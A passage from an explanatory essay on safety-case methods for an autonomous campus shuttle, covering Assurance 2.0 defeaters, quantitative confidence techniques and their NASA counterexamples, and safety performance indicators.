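Graydon explains that the philosopher Cohen originally used the notation differently, to rank scientific hypotheses within a field. Cohen's tests were in a fixed order, starting with the variables most likely to falsify a hypothesis, and each test included all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passed four tests had therefore survived everything that one with three passes had, and more. Cohen insisted that this made the numbers ranks, like places in a race, which cannot sensibly be added or subtracted. The SEI version adds up defeaters even though they have no order and do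 not include one another.

The grade gives all defeaters equal weight. If the shuttle's list contains only the wet leaves and a 2 cm error in the tape measure, eliminating either one yields 1|2. The SEI researchers acknowledge this and advise readers to ignore the fraction and look at the number of doubts that remain, because that is the work still to do. This is good advice for a project manager, but a regulator can't learn from that number whether the one remaining doubt is the tape measure or the leaves. Graydon recommends renaming the SEI's measure and telling regulators and developers plainly that its validity still needs careful study.

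### Side-claims and evidence that discriminates

In their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to argue that the system is safe and then attack the argument. They make a working rule of Rushby's earlier suggestion that every step from sub-claims to a claim should be deductive. Authors may use only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, replacing one claim with another, dividing a claim into parts, calculating, or bringing in evidence.

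A step often holds only under some condition, which the author has to write beside the step as a "side-claim". At the shuttle's top step, the side-claim would be that the list contains every hazard that could make the shuttle unacceptably dangerous. The trapped coat shows that this side-claim is false, but even a reviewer who has never thought of coats can ask what supports it.

Evidence can't be deductive, since test results never logically entail a claim about the next journey. Bloomfield and Rushby ask instead how well the evidence discriminates between the claim and its negation. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give a measure due to Good as an example:

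log [ *P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*) ]

Here *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim. The measure is the logarithm (to base 10) of the ratio between the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that the shuttle's detector works by day and by night, and the detector has passed every daytime test. A good detector might do this with probability 0.95, and one that fails only in the dark with probability 0.90. The ratio is 1.06 and its logarithm 0.02, so the daytime tests barely support the claim. Suppose the detector then passes a night test, which a good detector would pass with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.05. The ratio is 19 and the logarithm about 1.3. If the detector fails the night test, the logarithm is about −1.3 and the result is counter-evidence.

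These probabilities are invented, and in practice engineers would have little more basis for theirs. Bloomfield and colleagues say that nobody needs to put numbers into the formula. It is useful because engineers have to ask what the test would have shown if the claim were false. This is a more specific version of the question York's researchers ask, which is whether evidence is appropriate to the claim. An author can call a daytime test "appropriate" without imagining a detector that passes it and fails at night.

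Each claim in the argument is true, false or unsupported. If a sub-claim is false, the claim it supports becomes unsupported rather than false, because that claim may still be true. For example, on a damp road the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4, but it still stops in time. An unanswered defeater also makes the claim it attacks unsupported, along with the claims above it, up to the top claim.

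*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) calls a safety case "indefeasible" when its authors have considered and countered all reasonable objections so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy the system. They may then stop work on the case. Besides believing, correctly and with good evidence, that the shuttle is safe, they must be confident that they have overlooked nothing that would change their minds.

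Some doubts will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults, with good reason to think that two is enough for any expected mission. A third fault could still occur, so the developers estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, then either redesign the system or record that they accept the doubt. Any numerical confidence in the top claim is assigned afterwards, mostly in cases already judged sound.

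This standard is particularly hard to meet for autonomous systems. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons for trusting a machine-learning component after developers have built it, because such components lack the structure and design that could provide them. They mention the alternative of placing the component in an architecture where it needs little or no trust. For the shuttle, that could mean a simple distance sensor that applies the brakes whenever anything solid is in the way, regardless of the learned detector's output. The argument would then depend mostly on the simple sensor, which engineers can analyse, but the shuttle might also brake for drifting plastic bags.

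### Wet leaves on a hill

A defeater begins as a vague doubt. During a September review, an engineer attaches a note to the shuttle's braking claim: "I think the brakes are worse in autumn." Although nobody has investigated this doubt, the braking claim is now unsupported, and so are the claim that the shuttle stops for pedestrians and the top claim above it.

The team restates the doubt as a claim that can be true or false: "On wet leaves, the shuttle needs 15 m or more to stop." They test the brakes on wet leaves, measure 2 m/s² and calculate a stopping distance of 15.5 m from 25 km/h. In Assurance 2.0's terms, the defeater is now "sustained". Bloomfield and colleagues regard this as serious because the argument is unsound and the system may be unsafe. Rewriting the diagram won't help, so the operator lowers the autumn speed limit to 20 km/h.

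The defeater is still attached to the claim. To refute it, the team attaches a second defeater to the first: "On wet leaves, the shuttle stops in less than 15 m." Bloomfield and colleagues warn against chains in which each side merely denies the other's statement, since a double denial only restores the original claim. The second defeater adds new information by citing the lower limit and a calculation that the shuttle stops in 10.5 m from 20 km/h at 2 m/s². If it holds, the objection about leaves is false and the braking claim regains its support.

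A reviewer then asks about the hill behind the library. The road there descends one metre in ten, so gravity reduces the shuttle's braking on leaves from 2 m/s² to about 1 m/s². From 20 km/h, the shuttle travels 2.8 m before the brakes act and another 15.4 m before it stops, about 18 m in all. It would hit a pedestrian 15 m ahead at 2.5 m/s. The team's answer to the objection about leaves is therefore unsupported, so the objection is open again and the braking claim loses its support for the second time. On dry asphalt, the shuttle would stop on the hill in about 11.5 m even from 25 km/h. The claim fails only where leaves and slope coincide, so a team that examined the two separately could have dismissed the slope.

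The operator sets an autumn limit of 15 km/h on the hill, where the shuttle now stops in about 11 m. That answers the reviewer's objection, and the team keeps the whole exchange in the file as commentary so that nobody later raises the limit to improve the timetable. One doubt remains, because the engineers measured only one patch of leaves on one afternoon. The claim would fail on the hill if the leaves were slippery enough to reduce braking on level ground from 2 m/s² to about 1.65 m/s². The engineers can test more patches, or they can record this as a residual doubt and accept it because the road crew sweeps the hill every morning and the shuttle would be moving slowly in any collision. Whether this reason is good enough is a matter of judgement, but recording it lets the university's safety officer read it and disagree.

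### Searching for defeaters

The exchange above depended on a reviewer who happened to know the hill. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis but leave the methods to a separate document. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) mentions counter-cases, in which someone deliberately argues for the opposite of a claim, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a series of workshops for identifying defeaters. More recent work offers checklists, forms and software.

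Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched literature from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments that came with defeaters. Public examples are so rare that they found only six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories and illustrated the categories with drone examples.

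| Category | Example of a defeater or flawed argument |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The drone has flown successfully before, so all its parts work |
| Context of use | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Validity of evidence | The tests for maximum wind speed left out turbulent wind |
| Requirements | The interference detector is not sensitive enough |
| Structure | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
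| Adversaries | Somebody jams the communications on purpose |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles |

The logical category reuses a 2006 classification of fallacies. A shuttle team working down the table would probably reach the wet leaves under "context of use" and might reach the coat under "requirements", where one of the sub-types is a missing requirement. The last row is less helpful, because writing "unless something unforeseen happens" does not identify a specific problem. Gohar and colleagues admit that the sample is small and that the categories overlap. They also worry that fixed categories could limit creativity. They leave user studies to future work, so it is unknown whether teams with the checklist find more defeaters than teams without it.

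*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, June 2026), by largely the same group, examines how engineers record defeaters. It reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for good documentation, such as stating who found a defeater, what assumptions lie behind it and what risk remains after the response. Its form has questions about what, why, who, when, where and how. The group had noticed that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and the questions are meant to make authors explain how the failure would happen.

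Two case studies apply the form to a molecular device that computes with DNA and to a drone that must detect other aircraft beyond its pilot's view. The drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft, and its safety argument treats the combination as redundancy. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can make correlated errors, which the combination amplifies instead of cancelling. That is useful to have on record, but other entries on the card are hard to reconcile. It gives the frequency of the problem as 15 per cent of 100 missions and elsewhere mentions delayed evasion in two of eight test flights, without relating the figures. It also describes delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a violation of a 2-second limit. Somebody still has to check that the numbers entered on a form agree. The case studies show that people can fill in the cards, but no user study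 has tested whether reviewers make better decisions with them.

Language models can also propose defeaters. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024), in *CoDefeater*, gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, one claim at a time and asked it to act as a safety analyst and list every defeater. It received no examples or description of the system. They compared its answers with defeaters written by people, 103 for 61 claims in the CERN case and 20 for six claims about a drone's battery. In each case, the model fully matched more than half of these and partly matched more than a third. It completely missed 17 of the 123 (14 per cent). When asked for more defeaters about the battery, it also produced five plausible ones that the analysts had overlooked, including repeated evasive manoeuvres, for example to escape birds, which do attack drones.

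GPT-3.5 had trouble with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. One claim in the CERN case concerned the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not raise that question. The shuttle's 4 m/s² is a similar assumption, so a tool with this weakness might list twenty ways for the brakes to fail but no objection to the figure itself.

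Gohar and colleagues report in *CoDefeater* that some suggestions, such as budget constraints, were redundant or far-fetched, but they do not say how many. Without a false-alarm rate, readers cannot tell how much time the tool saves an analyst. If it produced ten suggestions for each of the 61 CERN claims, an analyst would have to read 610 to find matches for 103. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so its scores are a poor guide to what a current model would find or miss. In their 2025 taxonomy, Gohar and colleagues still describe such tools as limited to particular types of defeater and prone to making things up. Their 2026 paper cites newer work in which language models review whole assurance cases, a broader task than proposing objections to a single claim.

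### When to stop

None of these aids can show that a list of defeaters is complete. Before the bus driver spoke up, the people who wrote the shuttle's safety case could have answered every objection on their list and sincerely declared the case indefeasible.

The SEI researchers reply that authors should stop when new doubts seem unproductive, and that reviewers may disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility the "stopping criterion" for both writing and evaluating a case. Their criterion is more demanding, since a team may not leave a credible doubt unresolved because it is tired, but it does not tell the team how to recognise when it has met the criterion. Running out of ideas feels much the same to a team as having no problems left to find. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the judgement may depend on a hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect".

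The view is stronger as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. In an ordinary safety case, a reviewer with a worry may have to show that the shuttle is dangerous. Under Assurance 2.0, the reviewer only has to raise a credible objection, and the developer cannot complete the case without dealing with it. The rule doesn't help reviewers find hazards, but it prevents the developer from ignoring a reviewer who has found one.

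A long list of defeaters creates a separate problem. A team with 600 of them may spend its time on those that are easy to refute and reach the hill only in the last week before service begins. The SEI researchers say that authors should leave out low-impact defeaters, just as a hazard analyst would leave negligible hazards out of a safety case. That works for the tape measure but is riskier for defeaters whose impact is hard to see in advance, since few people would have given the slope much weight before they combined it with leaves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models, keeps every defeater on the list but proposes a way to decide which to tackle first. This is safer than deletion, because a defeater wrongly judged unimportant stays on the list and can be addressed later.

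Developers can also make the list of defeaters long on purpose. Gohar and colleagues warn in *Defeater Cards* of "defeater hacking", in which developers include harmless defeaters and omit or misclassify serious ones so that the case looks robust. Assurance 2.0 offers some protection because it doesn't weigh answered defeaters against open ones. If a developer refutes 99 defeaters and leaves the hundredth open, the top claim is still unsupported.

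The developer can still keep the claim by accepting the hundredth objection as a residual risk. Bloomfield and colleagues treat a residual risk as a false defeater when they evaluate an argument, so it no longer blocks the claim. The developer must justify the decision in writing, but only a human reader can tell whether the justification is good. A reviewer with one afternoon to spend on the shuttle's safety case should therefore start with the residual doubts, which record the problems the developers knew about and decided not to fix.

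## The view that confidence in the top claim should be calculated

Suppose the shuttle's safety case contains two residual doubts, one about slippery leaves on the hill and one about the detector at night, and the university can investigate only one before term starts. The safety officer can read a justification for each doubt and still not know which is larger, or whether the two together are too much to accept. Supporters of quantification want to assign a number to every item of evidence, calculate from these how much confidence the top claim deserves, and compare the result with a threshold. Nešić and colleagues (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, describe the idea that an assessor can consider a claim true if the calculated belief in it exceeds the threshold.

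Diemert and Weber (2025), who develop such methods at the University of Victoria in Canada, see the attraction in having one number, or a handful, that sums up confidence for the people who must decide. A stronger reason is that people combine uncertain premises badly. The claim that the shuttle stops for a pedestrian needs a detector that works, a signal that reaches the brakes, and brakes that work. A reviewer might be 95 per cent sure of the detector, 95 per cent sure of the signal and 90 per cent sure of the brakes. All three look solid, and a reviewer who goes by feel may well come away about 90 per cent sure of the whole. If the three are independent, the correct figure is

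0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.81

The doubt is therefore 19 per cent, nearly twice the doubt about the brakes alone. Nobody can do such sums in their head for a case with 200 claims, which is a better reason to calculate confidence than the one given in the papers on two quantitative techniques. Those papers assert that experimental psychology has shown how badly people handle inferences of this kind, but Graydon and Holloway (2016) note in a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, that the source cited for this is a paper by a computer scientist.

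### When doubts overlap

Multiplication may give the wrong answer if the sub-claims are not independent. But whatever the dependence, confidence cannot fall below

1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.80

This is the worst case, in which no two of the doubts come true together, so they add up. In the best case the doubts overlap completely, perhaps because a single corroded connector would make them all come true, and confidence is 0.90, the same as for the brakes. All these figures assume that the three sub-claims are enough to establish the claim.

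Bloomfield and Rushby offer both formulas for Assurance 2.0, calling them "product" and "sum of doubts", and expect reasonable estimates to fall between the two results. In this example, the range is only 0.80 to 0.81, which is too narrow if the doubts overlap.

Both formulas give very low confidence for large arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby take a step with three sub-claims and a side-claim, each held with confidence 0.99, and stack such steps four levels deep. The argument then rests on 256 items at the bottom, and the product of their confidences is less than 0.08. The sum of their doubts exceeds 1, so the other formula gives zero confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how to reconcile these results with the safety record of modern aircraft, and answer in part that the formulas ignore how particular systems work. An aircraft's control system recalculates its outputs many times a second,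 so it can correct a small error within a few cycles, and redundant equipment masks other errors. A confidence of 0.08 in a large case is therefore a poor guide to the real chance that the aircraft is safe, but it may still be useful for comparing two versions of the same case.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a statement and arrows show which statements depend on which. The analyst supplies a probability for each node with no inputs and, for every other node, a table of its probability under each combination of its inputs. Software then calculates the remaining probabilities. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) describes a version by Hobbs and Lloyd in which the analyst doesn't have to fill in the tables by hand. For each step, the analyst instead chooses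 whether the claim needs all its sub-claims or any one of them, how much each sub-claim matters, and how much doubt would remain even if all of them were true.

For the shuttle, a table with invented figures might look like this.

| Detector works | Brakes work | Probability that the shuttle stops for a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.98 |
| No | Yes | 0.60 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | No | 0 |

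The 0.60 gives some credit to the thermal camera, which can trigger the brakes when the main detector fails. If the detector works with probability 0.95 and the brakes with probability 0.90, confidence in the claim is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.86

The network can also represent a shared cause. If rain both blinds the detector and makes the leaves slippery, the analyst adds a node for rain with an arrow to each effect. If the analyst forgets the arrows, the software treats the two effects as independent.

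The 0.98 in the top row is the hardest number in the table to justify. It allows a 2 per cent chance that something goes wrong even though the detector and brakes both work. For the top step of the shuttle's safety case, the analyst would need a similar figure for hazards missing from the list, and before anybody thought of the trapped coat, there was no obvious way to choose between 2 per cent and 20 per cent.

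### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 that the detector works at night could mean either that nobody has tested it or that thorough tests gave equal evidence for and against it. The university should test the detector in the first case and get a better one in the second, but it can't tell from the probability which case it is in.

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, distinguishes the two situations. In the form most convenient for safety cases, the analyst divides a total weight of 1 into three parts. Belief is the weight of evidence for the claim, disbelief is the weight of evidence against it, and uncertainty is the weight left over. The untested detector gets 0 for belief, 0 for disbelief and 1 for uncertainty. The detector with balanced results gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Some techniques instead use "plausibility",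 which is belief plus uncertainty, or the most belief could become if all the missing evidence supported the claim.

A rule named after Dempster combines two sources that bear on the same claim. In an example by Ayoub and colleagues, which Graydon and Holloway reworked, a fault-tree analysis has belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.2, and a set of tests has 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The analyst multiplies each part of one by each part of the other. Pairs in which one source supports the claim and the other opposes it are contradictory. They have a total weight of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19, which the analyst throws away, dividing the remainder by 0.81 so that it again adds up to 1. The combined belief is

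(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.81 = 0.815

Disbelief is 0.111 and uncertainty is 0.074. Belief is now higher than for either source alone, which is reasonable only if the sources are independent. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that evidence in safety arguments is often not independent.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses a calculus called subjective logic to turn a whole argument diagram into a network of such three-part opinions, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) revises the opinions while the system is running. But a more expressive notation does not justify the formulas that calculate confidence in one claim from confidence in the claims that support it. Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche, who proposed a Dempster–Shafer technique in *A Model for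 Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), criticized earlier work on Bayesian networks for not justifying such formulas.

### Two lines of argument for the same claim

Confidence falls with each extra claim that an argument needs, but a second line of argument can raise it. Suppose that tests of the main detector leave 5 per cent doubt about whether the shuttle detects people in the dark, and tests of the thermal camera also leave 5 per cent. The claim loses its support only if both lines fail. If they are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent. If they share a flaw, the remaining doubt can be as high as the 5 per cent left by either line alone.

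Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. In *Multi-Legged Arguments*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003) made the effect of diversity on confidence a research subject in its own right. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a Bayesian network to study how much confidence a verification leg adds to a statistical testing leg for an idealised safety system. They compare the informal case for such arguments with the case for multi-version software, in which engineers run several versions of a program in the hope that they will not all fail together.

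Most real pairs of arguments probably lie between independence and complete overlap. Both shuttle teams may have used the same test dummy, which is taller and warmer than a child in a winter coat. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the dummy invalidates both sets of tests, and the rest of each line's 5 per cent doubt is independent. Together, the two lines leave about 1.2 per cent doubt, almost five times the figure for independent lines, and most of it comes from the dummy. A third line of argument that used the same dummy would still leave 1 per cent, so the university would do better to buy a smaller, colder dummy for its tests.

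Quantification is most useful in cases like this. The 1 per cent is a guess, but the conclusion would be much the same at 0.5 or 2 per cent.

### NASA's counterexamples

Several techniques use averaging, which avoids the tiny numbers that multiplication produces. Suppose a safety case has twenty hazards whose control is supported with 0.95 confidence and one whose control has no support. The average is (20 × 0.95 + 0) / 21 = 0.90, which seems high. But the top claim needs all twenty-one hazards to be under control, and the average doesn't show that control of one is unsupported.

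Graydon and Holloway found this weakness, among others, when they examined twelve techniques proposed in fifteen papers. Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one uses only weighted averages. Where they could, Graydon and Holloway first reproduced each paper's example. They then changed an input, often to an extreme value, and checked whether the result was still plausible. They kept the original weights and formulas wherever possible to make it hard to accuse them of misusing a technique.

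Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. The other three may also be unsound. Two had no worked example in their papers to reproduce, and Graydon and Holloway could reproduce the third's example but found it unsuitable for building a counterexample.

In six techniques, good evidence for one claim could mask missing evidence or counter-evidence elsewhere. The main illustration extends an example by Ayoub and colleagues to twenty-one equally weighted hazards.

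| Version of the argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hazard has good support | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| The proof for one hazard is worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating history contradicts the claim about one hazard | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

In the second version, someone entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, so the proof does not show what it was meant to show. In the third, a hazard has been occurring far more often than its limit allows. Belief in the top claim hardly changes in either case. Ayoub and colleagues reject an argument when uncertainty is very high relative to belief, and all three versions pass that test. An analyst who looked only at the final figure might see no reason to investigate.

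Another kind of counterexample, which affected three techniques, depends on how the analyst groups hazards. Graydon and Holloway take the version with the worthless proof and merge nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or its evidence. They report that belief falls from 0.765 to 0.079, which would make the argument unacceptable. But they seem to have divided the total for the three remaining hazards by 21 instead of 3. The formula they quote gives a belief of 0.555, with disbelief at 0.370 and uncertainty at 0.075. Because uncertainty stays low, the merged argument would still pass the test. The objection still holds in a weaker form, since regrouping the hazards shouldn't lower belief by 0.21.

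Multiplication doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If an analyst assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of twenty-one independent hazards, the product is 0.34. If the analyst merges nineteen of them and assigns the merged hazard 0.95 as well, the product rises to 0.86. A consistent analyst would assign the merged hazard 0.38, but an expert asked about "collisions" as a single hazard is unlikely to give that number.

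The remaining counterexamples rely on flaws specific to three techniques. One of these techniques, by Nair and colleagues, uses four questions to judge whether a hazard log is trustworthy, including whether there are records of attendance at hazard workshops and information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence, one of whom checks the other's work. The analyst can answer all four questions with a confident yes, because a record of incompetence is information on competence, so the technique rates the log as highly trustworthy.

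The SERENE project's method assesses how often failures occur and how severe they are in separate nodes, then combines them. A system whose worst failure is extremely rare therefore gets the same safety assessment as one whose worst failure happens once in 1,000 uses, provided the overall spread of frequencies and severities is the same. The example for Zhao and colleagues' technique starts with 85 per cent confidence that the hazard list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway raise this to 99.9 per cent and then lower it to 0.1 per cent, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90 to 86 per cent. Applied to the shuttle, the technique could leave the operator 86 per cent confident that the shuttle is safe, despite being almost certain that the hazard list is incomplete.

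Even a technique without such flaws needs good inputs, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for them. Reliability data exist for some industrial components, but nobody has comparable figures for how strongly a code review supports a claim about software. Few of the papers explain how to use the result either, so a regulator who receives a figure of 80 per cent can't tell whether it is high enough.

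The counterexamples show that these techniques can mislead, but they don't establish how often this happens. Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique could fail in odd cases and still beat unaided judgement on average, but anyone who claims this has to show it by experiment. They also do not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong. The papers on six of the twelve techniques presented them as still under development.

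### Thirty-one students and twenty-one experts

Only two techniques came with empirical evidence. Cyra and Górski divided 31 Master's students into three groups, each working on a different type of argument step. The students judged how strongly the premises supported a conclusion, and repeated some of these judgements. A student's two answers for the same step typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories on a five-point scale, depending on the type of step. The technique's results differed from the students' answers by 0.66 to 1.10 categories, which is about as much as a student's answers differed when repeated.

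Graydon and Holloway call these results encouraging but point out that Cyra and Górski used the same experiment to set the technique's parameters and to test it. About ten students per group judged only a few example arguments, and safety engineers might judge differently. If people are bad at combining uncertain premises, as proponents of calculation argue, a formula that reproduces their answers may also reproduce their mistakes.

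Nair and colleagues presented their technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Respondents sometimes give the answer they think researchers want, and these experts had no data on the technique's accuracy. The survey is evidence that the experts found the idea appealing.

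### Logic first, numbers afterwards

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the older techniques went wrong because they used probability both to measure confidence and, implicitly, to check whether the argument was sound. (They write that all twelve failed, which overstates NASA's result.) In Assurance 2.0, reviewers check soundness first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. In NASA's example, the worthless proof would leave the claim about its hazard unsupported, and therefore the top claim too, so reviewers would never calculate the 0.765.

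This solves the masking problem, at least where reviewers notice that the proof is worthless. It does not improve the input numbers or settle how to group hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby call the calculation useful but inexact, and allow analysts to override it. They recommend it mainly for less critical systems, where a developer may want to accept less confidence in exchange for cheaper evidence, and for weighing residual doubts, as in the safety officer's choice between leaves and night tests. They expect to rely on an overall human judgement for the decision to deploy.

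Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, therefore make probability one of four perspectives, alongside logical soundness, the search for objections and residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, present a new method for calculating confidence that uses the way claims break down into sub-claims. They describe it as "simple, systematic and sound". "Sound" here refers to the calculation, which still gives a poor answer if the engineer enters a confidence of 0.95 that should have been 0.7.

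In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (2025), Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian company DNV, argue against expressing confidence as a number, because a number does not show how somebody arrived at it. They mark a claim true or false only when the knowledge behind it is strong, meaning that the evidence points clearly in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trusted and its method is recognised. Otherwise they usually mark it uncertain, unless someone can reliably control or monitor whether the claim holds. If the justification for a step in the argument is false or uncertain, they mark the conclusion uncertain, however good the sub-claims are.

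They show how to turn this rule into a probability and then warn against doing so. With *A* for the sub-claims, *B* for the justification and *C* for the conclusion, the formula is

*P*(*C*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*) + 0.5 × (1 − *P*(*B*))

If the sub-claims have a probability of 0.95 and the justification has a probability of 0.5, the conclusion gets 0.725. That suggests moderate support for the claim, even though nobody has grounds to believe its justification. The three-valued version avoids this false precision, but it would label both of the safety officer's doubts "uncertain", which removes the comparison that made numbers attractive. Hafver and colleagues reply that assessors should not accept an argument while any uncertainty remains. They illustrate the method with a tool that finds cracks in images and state that they have not yet validated it on real cases.

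Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus, is a compromise in which analysts express belief in words, on a nine-level scale from "reject" to "certain", and write rules for combining these levels. One such rule takes the lowest level among the sub-claims, which would prevent twenty well-supported sub-claims about hazards from masking one that has no support.

In their 2026 paper, Diemert and Weber also estimate how much work such methods require. For an argument with about 350 nodes, their estimates average 13 hours for Certus, 14 for a Bayesian network and 26 for a Dempster–Shafer method. They calculated these figures from assumed times of five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step in the argument, both of which they say they chose by intuition. Most of the difference arises because the Dempster–Shafer method needs two decisions per item of evidence,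 or ten minutes. If the estimates are even roughly right, effort is a weaker objection than it seemed in 2016, though five minutes is very little time to decide how much to trust a set of brake tests.

### Calculated confidence and real accidents

Practitioners seem wary of calculating confidence. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners and found that they preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. The sample is small, and the interviews are not direct evidence of how accurate quantitative methods are. But if the preference is widespread, there will be few real cases in which to check their accuracy.

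Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests for techniques that calculate confidence. Different analysts who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also give similar results. Systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents and incidents. None of the twelve techniques had passed the third test by 2016, and no later study appears to have compared calculated confidence with what happened to the systems in service.

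If the confidence figures are accurate, about five in every hundred top claims held at 0.95 should turn out to be false. Testing this would be difficult because a researcher would need a large collection of safety cases, most of which are confidential, and some way to discover which claims were false. Accidents alone would reveal too few of them, since a shuttle with weak brakes can run for years without having to brake for a pedestrian on wet leaves.

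## The view that a safety case must be tested against operation

Supporters of a more empirical view want operators to keep measuring a system's performance throughout its service and to compare the results with the claims in its safety case. Engineers can find out that a shuttle's brakes are weak by measuring them, for example, without waiting for an accident. Supporters regard a safety case for an open environment, such as a public road, as a set of predictions about how well the brakes will grip, how people will behave and how often sensors will fail. Some of these predictions will prove wrong in operation, however careful the engineers were.

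Traditional practice leaves little room for testing a safety case against operation. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) describe the usual case as a static document that engineers write to get a system approved and should rarely have to update. On this view, if the argument has to change after the system enters service, it was invalid to begin with. Denney prefers to think of a safety case as "an active document you use to govern your activities" (NASA, *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases*, 2020).

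*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced the dynamic safety case, which engineers connect to operating data and revise as the data come in. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* illustrates the need for it with pages from a Boeing 757 handbook, first as printed and then with a pilot's handwritten annotations. A safety argument based on the printed pages may not describe what the crew does.

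### A measurement with a threshold and a claim

A fleet produces far more data than anyone can compare with a safety case, so somebody has to choose which metrics to check. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products written mainly by Philip Koopman, uses safety performance indicators for this. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), by Koopman and Aaron Kane, defines an indicator as an evidence-based metric that is compared with a threshold to test one of the safety case's claims. The standard has since adopted the paper's wording.

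In this definition, "evidence" means that the value is measured, not calculated from theory. The definition also requires a threshold, because a metric without one has no bearing on safety. A camera that misses 1 per cent of objects, for example, may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the vehicle's other sensors detect. A metric that bears on no claim is a general performance metric, such as Koopman and Kane's example of how smoothly a vehicle corners. Passengers care about this, and it may correlate with crashes, but it can't show that anything in the safety case is false.

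For the shuttle, the distinction might look like this, with invented thresholds.

| Measurement | Threshold | Claim or assumption it tests | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration under full braking | At least 3 m/s² | The brakes slow the shuttle at 4 m/s² everywhere on the route | Leading |
| Pedestrians whom the thermal camera detects and the main detector misses | At most 1 in 1,000 | The detector finds the pedestrian at 15 m | Leading |
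| Collisions with pedestrians | None | The shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian | Lagging |
| Sideways jolt in corners | None set | None | General performance metric |

Lagging indicators count harm or incidents that have already happened, while leading indicators measure things that tend to go wrong beforehand. According to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, UL 4600 does not accept a set of only lagging indicators.

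Ratiu and colleagues also point out that indicators are better at refuting claims than at confirming them. A breach means that the claim is false, but not every false claim leads to a breach. For example, if both of the shuttle's detectors miss the same child in a thick coat, the comparison in the second row won't reveal the error.

### From a breach to a revised argument

Dynamic safety cases follow a loop of four activities: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. Engineers first look for assurance deficits and link them to things they can measure, such as grip or traffic density. They attach an indicator with a threshold to each claim or assumption that matters, and the fleet then collects the data.

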